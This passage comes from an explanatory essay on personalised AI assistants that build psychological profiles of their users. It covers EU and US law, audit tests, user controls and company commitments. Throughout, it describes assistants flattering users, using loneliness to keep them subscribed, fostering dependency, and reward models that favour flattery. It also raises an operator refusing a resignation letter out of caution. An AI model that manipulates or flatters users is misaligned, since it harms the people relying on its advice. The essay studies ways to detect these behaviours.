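That leaves the ban on manipulation, which may cover loneliness, according to the guidelines. "I would miss our evenings" is arguably deceptive, but paying €15 a month is hardly significant harm. A regulator would need evidence of something worse, such as debt or a decline in mental health. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with a warm chatbot did not significantly harm emotional health, so an ordinary case like Ingrid's would probably fail.

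The EU's older consumer law fits her case better. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans aggressive practices, including undue influence that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice. One factor in judging a practice is whether the trader knowingly exploits a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. It is usually hard to prove what a trader knew, but here the memory entry would be good evidence. The operator could still argue that no employee knew what the system had stored, or that a lonely winter is not serious enough.

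Ingrid would also have to prove that the line affected her decision. Suppose 10 per cent of people change their minds and stay when the chatbot simply confirms a cancellation, and 12 per cent do when it uses the line about missing them. If the line drives nobody away, it explains why only 2 in every 12 people stayed, or 17 per cent, so Ingrid could not show that she was probably one of them. A regulator doesn't have to prove what happened to her, because the directive covers practices *likely* to change the decision of the average consumer, or of the average member of a targeted or vulnerable group. If 100,000 people tried to cancel, the line would keep an extra 2,000 of them paying, but the operator could reply that the average person cancelled anyway.

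On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out two clarifications that would help Ingrid. Continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a decision the law protects, and vulnerability could result from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. Those circumstances would still have to be grave enough to impair her judgement.

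The proposal would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate. When the Commission itself enforces the rules, fines could reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. It is unclear whether a sentence the model generates is part of the interface, but a regulator could reasonably argue that it is, because the draft covers "operating" an interface as well as designing it.

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal bans profile-based advertising only when it targets minors or uses special category data. An ad chosen because Ingrid fears failure would be outside that ban, although the general rules on unfair practices might still cover it. The proposal also restricts personalised prices for people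 the trader knows to be vulnerable, but doesn't require traders to collect more data to find out who is. This protects privacy, but it also gives traders a reason to avoid finding out. The provider of an assistant that has already stored "lonely" in a user's profile would find it harder to claim ignorance.

In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it leaves too much of the work to users. The Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after entering into force, so they can't help anyone before the end of 2027.

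### The same profile in California

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but California's law covers inferences more explicitly than the GDPR does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA* (2022) explains that the California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to create a profile of a consumer. The statute's examples of what such a profile might reflect include psychological trends, predispositions and attitudes, which closely fit an inference such as "fears failure".

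The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022) concluded that consumers have a right to know the inferences a company itself generates about them, which had been in doubt. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2022), this right applies only if the inference comes from information that already counts as personal and the business uses it to create a profile. An entry in an assistant's memory would normally meet both conditions. The opinion is advisory, though courts usually take such opinions seriously.

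Ingrid could also ask the operator to correct the entry, but proving it wrong would be as difficult as in Dublin. Deleting it may be harder. The statute lets her delete information that a business has collected *from* her, and an operator could argue that it produced the inference itself. She could then delete the chat about her fears, but the operator could keep what it inferred from it.

The main federal law for the lonely subscriber is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial. So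 a €15 charge, though too small for the AI Act, could qualify if enough people paid the equivalent in dollars. The operator would probably argue that anyone can avoid the injury by pressing "cancel", and the FTC would have to show why lonely users find that difficult.

States have similar laws, and on 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI that test how far those laws reach. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* uses Arizona's complaint as a guide to the arguments. One allegation is that OpenAI deceived users by hiding its use of sycophancy and humanlike behaviour to foster dependency. If a court accepted this, an operator could break the law by failing to disclose such methods, even if everything it did say was true. The allegations remain unproven, and they concern how the product treats users generally, not whether it exploits individual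 profiles. On the same day, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, including their privacy policies.

Chatbot-specific laws would help Ingrid less, because they mainly protect children. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all 12 laws require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Most also require reasonable measures against emotional manipulation and dependency, but only for minors. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

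New York has since gone further. From 1 January 2027, the state will prohibit a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, with penalties that can include destroying data or shutting down the chatbot (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). More laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year. The New York ban would not cover Ingrid, who is 43. She would be told that she is talking to software, but she already knows that.

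### A misjudged attitude to risk

Financial advisers must give advice that suits the client, a duty that general-purpose assistants don't have. MiFID II requires an investment firm to ask a client about risk and about her knowledge, finances and objectives, and then to recommend only what suits her. A more detailed EU regulation from 2017 requires the firm to take reasonable steps to make sure the information is reliable. The firm has to ask questions that clients are likely to understand, use risk-assessment tools that are fit for purpose, and check the client's answers for consistency. If it lacks the information it needs, it must not make a recommendation. The firm remains responsible for the advice even when it uses software to give it.

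These requirements are close to what the research on measurement error would support. Suppose Ingrid's bank in Dublin runs an assistant that infers "low risk tolerance" from her bad days in March and recommends an all-bond fund. To show a breach, she could argue that the bank had no reasonable basis for trusting its tool, without having to prove her true attitude to risk. The same-person audit by Bakshi and colleagues is the kind of test that would support her. Compensation would be harder because her loss would consist of missed gains, and she would have to show how much better off suitable advice would have left her.

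The duty depends on who gives the advice and what they recommend. MiFID II defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about particular financial instruments. "Buy this bond fund" qualifies if the firm presents it as suitable for her, but "Put 30 per cent in stocks" generally doesn't, because it names no product. The models in the audit by Bakshi and colleagues gave the second kind of advice, so even the largest swings in it might not have triggered the duty. Ross and Lo's models chose products and would have come closer to triggering it.

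A general-purpose assistant that named a fund for Ingrid after reading her profile might be giving investment advice without authorisation. The operator would reply that it sells a writing and research tool and tells users not to rely on it for financial decisions. That reply gets weaker as the assistant learns more about her. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) that the publisher of an investment newsletter didn't have to register as an adviser, partly because the newsletter gave everyone the same impersonal advice. That reason doesn't apply to an assistant that adapts its recommendations to one user's fears.

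If the suitability rules don't apply, the other legal protections are weak. The GDPR's Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but an assistant that recommends a portfolio leaves the decision to Ingrid. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 by holding that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling might cover a service that automatically invests her money according to an inferred risk score. It would be hard to apply to advice she is free to ignore, even though Luettgau and colleagues found that most people reported following an assistant's advice.

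The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not investment advice. The amendments in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), approved in June, also postponed some of the Act's duties. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so the directive might help someone whom a companion chatbot had made ill. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as Ingrid's missing returns.

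Consumer law could still apply if the operator had advertised "advice matched to your risk tolerance" without good evidence that its profiles measure risk tolerance. Ingrid or a regulator would have to prove that the claim was misleading and likely to affect a consumer's decision, which is easier than proving what her attitude to risk was. An operator that made no such claim, named no products and left the final choice to her could misjudge her for years without clearly breaking any of these rules.

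## Reviewing a personalised assistant: tests, controls and duties

The law can miss this kind of bad advice, so someone has to check for it directly. Suppose an operator plans an update that lets its assistant use an inferred psychological profile when it advises people on work and money. The operator's staff, an outside auditor or a regulator could review the update with the checks below. The checks that take less work come early, so that nobody spends months following users only to find that the profiles are close to random.

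| Check | What the reviewer measures | What should stop the release | Who can run it, and with what access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the attributes in use match a written list | An attribute in use that is not on the list | Staff or a regulator, with the stored profiles; outsiders in part, with test accounts |
| Accuracy and stability | Agreement with what users say when asked; movement in advice when the system infers the profile again | A profile no better than a typical one given to everybody, or movement above a set limit | Anyone who can supply test profiles and users' own answers |
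| Answers with and without the profile | Changes in facts, warnings, options and certainty | A changed fact, a missing warning, or undue agreement above a set limit | Anyone with test accounts |
| Comparison group | Differences between users randomly given personalisation and users without it | No such group, or a harm that could exceed a set limit | The operator, or researchers working with it |
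| Later outcomes | Decisions, regret and options considered, some weeks on | A harm that could exceed a set limit | As above, with permission to contact users, including those who left |
| Rewards | Which answers training and release decisions favour | Higher scores for flattery than for correct advice | Staff, or an auditor with the reward model and the release criteria |
| Recipients | Where information about the user goes | A recipient the user was not told about | Staff or a regulator, with records of data flows; outsiders in part |

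The limits are matters of judgement, and an operator that sets them after seeing the results will be tempted to choose limits it has already met. Bakshi and colleagues fixed theirs in advance when they tested whether a clarifying question steadies financial advice. The question had to reduce the movement caused by mistaken answers, keep at least 80 per cent of the response to real changes, and move advice by less than 3 points for clients who had not changed. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, advice for these unchanged clients moved by 2.8 points, but the model still failed because the 90 per cent interval, 2.1 to 3.5, extended above the limit. A release review should also fix its limits in advance and require the operator to show that the harm is below them, so that a small, noisy test counts against the operator.

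### From a purpose to a list of attributes

The operator should write down what the profile is for and which part of an answer each attribute may change. For Ingrid's two questions, her rent, savings and salary could affect any of the advice. Her stated values could determine which option the assistant discusses first, and her stated risk attitude could affect the share of stocks it suggests. The operator would leave "lonely" and "fears failure" off the list unless somebody could name an answer about her savings that those attributes would improve.

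A system can bypass a list of forbidden words even if nobody intends it to. If the operator bans "anxious", the model may store "likes reassurance" instead, or store nothing and respond directly to Ingrid's old messages. A reviewer can test for this by creating two accounts with the same facts and adding a few worried messages about March to one of them. If the assistant recommends different funds to the two accounts, it is using the anxiety, whatever its records contain.

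### Accuracy, and steadiness that isn't sameness

To check accuracy, the reviewer asks consenting users about themselves before showing them what the system inferred, then compares their answers with the inferred profiles. The inferred profiles should match the answers better than a single typical profile used for everyone would.

Testing stability requires the same-person audit, in which the reviewer infers one person's profile twice and compares the resulting advice. An assistant could pass by giving everyone nearly the same advice, so Bakshi and colleagues divide the *swing* (the average change in one client's advice) by the *spread* (the standard deviation of advice across clients). The ratio was between 0.43 and 0.52 for the seven models they audited.

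A simple calculation helps to interpret that. If recommendations follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, two clients picked at random will differ on average by

2*s*/√π ≈ 1.13*s*.

A ratio of 1.13 would mean that one client's two portfolios differ as much as the portfolios of two different clients. By this measure, the models' advice to the same client varied 38 to 46 per cent as much as their advice to different clients. The comparison is rough because many of the actual recommendations are exactly zero.

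Developers often test an adviser on a fixed set of invented clients and check that the advice varies sensibly between them. Bakshi and colleagues point out that this test rewards the same sensitivity that amplifies noise. The main audit in their alternative approach, including its checks, took 47,264 requests and cost only about $98.

Suppose the assistant recommends that Ingrid hold 20 per cent in stocks based on her spring chats and 46 per cent based on her autumn chats, although her finances are the same. On £40,000, the difference is £10,400. If the operator had set a limit of 10 percentage points on such differences, it should take the inferred risk attitude out of the update and have the assistant ask her instead. If the operator wants to discount uncertain answers, it should do so in its own software, where a reviewer can check the arithmetic, rather than with a warning in the prompt.

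### Eight weeks of the same question

The four-way comparison of profiles used to detect flattery also belongs among these tests. An answer that does not challenge Ingrid's "two years" fails, whichever profile the assistant had.

Reviewers also need to test series of replies. Li and colleagues argue that individually acceptable replies can add up to a harmful pattern, and suggest varying the order in which users reveal things, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. A reviewer could have a simulated Ingrid ask about resigning once a week for eight weeks without adding any facts. The assistant should stay equally certain throughout. If "worth considering" becomes "you clearly need to leave", the assistant is treating its own earlier replies as evidence.

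Simulated users are good enough for this test because it concerns what the assistant does, but, as Li and colleagues warn, they can't show how people would feel. The reviewer also has to test the version users will get, with its real instructions and memory settings, because these can change how the same model behaves.

The remedy depends on the fault. If the assistant keeps relying on a mistaken assumption, it should check that assumption with the user. If it carries personal details from one part of the user's life into another, it should get permission first. Limiting the length of conversations would fix neither problem. The assistant also should not start arguing with users who repeat a question. Li and colleagues cite a social media study in which exposure to opposing views could increase political polarisation.

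### Following people with and without personalisation

To measure how personalisation affects people, the operator withholds it from a random group of users for several months. It has to compare the groups as originally assigned, counting anyone who switches personalisation off as part of the personalised group. Otherwise, the unhappiest users would drop out of that group and its results would look better.

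Li and colleagues describe a four-week chatbot study by Fang and colleagues in which the chatbot versions assigned to people had no significant effects on the measured outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to fare worse. Because people chose how much to use it, the second finding does not show whether heavy use harmed them or whether people who were already struggling used the chatbot more.

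The groups must be large. Suppose 10 per cent of people without personalisation later regret a decision they discussed with the assistant. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 12 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.11 × 0.89 / 0.02² ≈ 3,800 replies.

If one person in five replies, the operator has to contact 19,000 in each group. A large company can do that easily, but an academic team usually can't.

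Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a harm affects a share *p* of users, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if 3,800 replies included no serious cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300, or nearly 8,000 people among ten million users. A trial of this size can support a release, but the operator would still need a way to hear about serious cases afterwards.

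Some weeks after Ingrid's conversation, a reviewer could ask her what she decided, which options she considered and whether she knew that the advice depended on an inference about her. Li and colleagues recommend checking that users understood the purpose of a recommendation and could have declined it. They also cite a three-week study in which sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real social interactions. The reviewer therefore has reason to ask Ingrid whether she still talks decisions over with her sister.

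### What training rewards and where the profile goes

A reviewer with access to the reward model can give it two replies to Ingrid's "two years" message, the flattering one (*F*) and the one that corrects her (*B*). The flattering reply should score lower. The reviewer then adds her profile (*U*) and calculates

[*r*(*F*, *U*) − *r*(*B*, *U*)] − [*r*(*F*) − *r*(*B*)].

If the result is positive over a few hundred such pairs, the profile increases the reward for flattery, and training will tend to teach the assistant to use profiles that way. The reviewer should also read the criteria managers use to approve a release. If the only requirement is that an update increase the number of return visits, the reviewer should stop the update even when the reward model looks sound.

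A reviewer can trace who receives the profile by planting an unusual false detail in a test account, such as a fear of cable cars, and watching for it in ads, web searches and connected apps. Finding the detail there proves that it was passed on, but its absence proves little because data can reach a company that never shows the user anything. To check for such hidden transfers, staff or a regulator would have to compare the operator's contracts and records of data flows with what it told users.

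Suppose that, in the invented review, the assistant gets Ingrid's arithmetic right in every version and sends her profile only where expected, but fails on stability and becomes more certain each week. The operator could release a version that uses her rent and her stated values, but should hold back the inferred risk attitude and stop the assistant from using its own past recommendations as evidence until it passes the eight-week test.

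### Who gets to look

The operator's staff can see everything, but their employer wants to release the assistant. An outside auditor can see as much under a confidentiality agreement, but the operator usually pays for the audit. A regulator may be able to demand records without relying on the operator's goodwill, if the law allows it and the regulator has staff who can interpret them.

Independent researchers can study only test accounts and data that users donate. Using donated histories, Dash and colleagues found a gap between OpenAI's policy on sensitive memories and its practice, but such data contain only what the company exports. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used GPT-5 to label stored memories, partly by categories that OpenAI considers especially sensitive, such as passwords and medical records. This is a fair way to judge a company because it applies the company's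 own standard.

An operator could give outsiders much more access without exposing any customer's data. It could let vetted researchers submit invented profiles and chat histories to the version it plans to release, and see the answers, the memories the system writes and the reward model's scores. They could then carry out most of the early checks and the test of the reward model, but would still need the operator's help to compare groups of real users.

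### Controls in the user's hands

**Editable profiles** let Ingrid correct an entry she can read. An edit is useful only if it changes the assistant's answers, so a reviewer should change "values security" to "values independence" and check that the assistant now discusses a different option first. Editing also takes effort. Kirk and colleagues worry that personalisation can depend on users' unpaid labour, and that minority groups may have to do the most of it because the defaults suit them least. If Ingrid never opens the settings page, she should not be blamed for errors in her profile.

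**Asking before inferring** has the best evidence, at least for risk attitude, but constant questions would be tiresome. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes publicly how the company wants its models to behave, recommends weighing the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. In one of its examples, a user asks who plays for "the giants", and the assistant relies on a memory that the user supports the San Francisco team. A wrong guess there wastes a few seconds. But if a wrong guess about Ingrid's attitude to risk would cost her £500, even a system that is right 95 per cent of the time would lose her £25 on average by guessing instead of asking.

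**Expiry dates** suit moods better than facts. An operator could halve the weight of an emotional remark every month. By October, a remark Ingrid made in March would have 1/2⁷ of its original weight, which is less than 1 per cent. Her rent should keep its full weight until she moves. An expiry date achieves little if the system has already copied the remark into a summary or can infer the same thing again from the old chat.

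**Processing on the user's own device** keeps the profile off the operator's servers, which makes it harder for staff, advertisers or hackers to obtain. It doesn't make the profile more accurate or the assistant less prone to flattery. If the device sends difficult questions to a larger model elsewhere, it may have to send part of the profile too. Local processing also makes it harder for a reviewer to find harmful patterns across many users.

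**Separating advice from advertising** can mean separating software, data or incentives. OpenAI says it separates the software, but in much of the world its ads can still draw on memory. It has also promised not to target ads using data synced from connected health accounts, and could make a similar promise about the fears and moods its systems infer. Separating software or data would not remove the incentive to keep people talking.

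**A display of the model's current guesses about the user** could reveal guesses that the operator never stored. Chen and colleagues found such guesses in a model's activations and built a dashboard that showed them during a chat and let people change them. Participants liked seeing the guesses and used them to expose biased answers. The display is an estimate and can be wrong about what the model computes. Guesses about values and attitudes should appear only after the assistant has asked the user about them, so that the display doesn't sway the answer.

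These controls work on single entries and single answers. Li and colleagues add that users should be able to report a pattern without identifying one offending sentence. A report button beside each message doesn't allow this. If Ingrid felt the assistant had been nudging her away from freelancing since spring, she would need a way to report the whole series of messages.

### Why consent and satisfaction are weak safeguards

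Ingrid turns on memory so that she doesn't have to keep telling the assistant her rent. That setting may also let the system infer, months later, that she fears failure. She could not have considered that inference when she agreed, because the system had not yet made it. Consent still matters because it lets people refuse a profile altogether, but it gives them little protection against a particular use of the profile that they never see.

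User satisfaction fails as a test for a related reason. People who don't notice an assistant's influence have no reason to complain about it. In several of the studies above, people were about equally satisfied with assistants that had served them well and those that had served them badly.

Complaints can even mislead an operator about what to fix. Suppose an assistant wrongly steers 2,000 of its 100,000 users, and 5 per cent of those 2,000 notice and complain, making 100 complaints. If 1 per cent of the other 98,000 complain about sound advice they did not want to hear, that adds 980. About nine in ten complaints would then be about good advice, and an operator that tried to reduce complaints would make its assistant more agreeable.

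What users say is still worth considering, although they can't report an option they never saw. They can report accurately that an assistant was rude or had forgotten their rent, and a lonely person who says a chat helped may be right.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have promised

OpenAI tells its models to speak up when a conversation "may conflict with the user's broader, long-term goals", and to respect the user's decision once the user understands the concern. A model must not pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI". In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the approved reply explains that the free plan may be enough. When another user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, the approved reply begins "Only you can decide what's right for you". Presumably a model should treat a question about leaving a job the same way.

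OpenAI ranks these rules by authority, which affects what personalisation can override. Nobody can override the ban on revenue goals. The rule about long-term goals is only a guideline, the lowest rank, so cues such as a user's history can override it without anybody asking. OpenAI promises that personalisation in ChatGPT will never override anything ranked above a guideline.

So if Ingrid's memory contained "dislikes being second-guessed", the model might treat it as a reason not to mention keeping six months' rent in cash. The model should still correct "two years", because truthfulness ranks higher and only an explicit instruction can change it. OpenAI may not intend this gap, and a reviewer could find out whether it matters by adding that line to a test profile. The promise covers only OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages other companies that build on its models to follow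 the same principles but doesn't require it, although they must obey its usage policies.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to optimising answers for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". It also describes the Spec as partly a target and says the Spec covers the model but not the whole product, which includes memory. Its rule against remembering sensitive details unless the user asks is on a help page instead.

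*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec. OpenAI designed them to cover as many rules as possible with a small number of examples, so a reviewer would have to repeat the relevant examples with many different profiles. The rules also change. An August revision clarified how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, such as Ingrid's "two years" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

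Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the character the company wants its model to have. Anthropic says the document plays a crucial role in training. Claude is meant to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as immediate wishes, and to avoid encouraging reliance that the user would reject on reflection. This is close to the definition of interests a reviewer needs, but harder to test than a rule about upselling. Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals".

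In January 2026, Google introduced a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's other Google services. Google said that Gemini aims to avoid making proactive assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, but will discuss them if the user asks. This rule covers inference, where a psychological profile begins, as well as storage. Because Google described only an aim, a reviewer would have to measure how often Gemini fails to meet it.

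### A duty of loyalty

Doctors and financial advisers owe their clients loyalty because clients tell them private things and can't easily check their work. An assistant with a psychological profile of its user puts its operator in a similar position. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that online companies should be "information fiduciaries" with similar duties to their users. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later proposed a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them.

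Such a duty could fill some gaps in existing law. If an operator earned commission on a fund and its assistant used the "upset by losses" entry in Ingrid's profile to sell her the fund, she would have to show that the operator had used her profile for its own gain and against her interests, but would not have to prove deception or significant harm.

One objection to a legal duty to serve users' interests is that it could make operators paternalistic. An operator might refuse to write Ingrid's resignation letter for fear that she would sue if her freelancing failed. This problem is serious if the duty is to achieve what is best for her, but much smaller if the duty is not to work against her, because a court can see that a hidden commission conflicts with her interests without deciding whether she should be a translator.

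Critics also find the duty vague. A financial adviser has a defined job, while an assistant may help the same person with a pension, a poem and a divorce. Courts have clarified similar duties case by case, but that takes years, and cautious operators might withdraw useful features in the meantime. Legislators could begin with specific rules, such as a ban on using inferred fears to sell things.

Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a deeper objection to a duty of loyalty in 2019. They argued that a doctor can usually earn a living by treating patients well, but a company funded by advertising profits from users' attention and data, and its directors already owe loyalty to shareholders. Requiring the company to be loyal to users as well might change little and make the business look respectable. Defenders can reply that shareholders have no right to profits from breaking the law, so a statute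 could settle which duty comes first. That reply works where the duty is specific enough to enforce, but the company would still have an incentive to exploit attention and data, so a reviewer would still need to see the rewards and release criteria.

Testing also costs money. The same-person audit is cheap, but paying £5 to each of the 7,600 people who answer a follow-up survey would cost £38,000 before any analysis. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it could ruin a small company. Li and colleagues would match the evidence to the assistant's role, so a tool for one isolated task would need far less than a permanent personal adviser. Kirk and colleagues also favour rules that depend on the level of risk. Under such rules, an operator that doesn't infer psychological traits could skip most of the checks, which would give small companies a good reason not to infer them.

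The hardest objection to auditing is that it requires more of the data it is supposed to protect. To find out whether an assistant exploits lonely people, somebody has to know who is lonely. Li and colleagues warn that a safety system could itself become a reason for surveillance, and call for consent, limited retention and secure access. Most of the early checks can avoid the problem by using invented accounts. When following up real users, the operator should rely on volunteers, collect only the answers it needs and delete them after the review. Volunteers may be less private or less troubled than people who refuse, so even a careful audit is likely to miss some of the users whose answers matter most.
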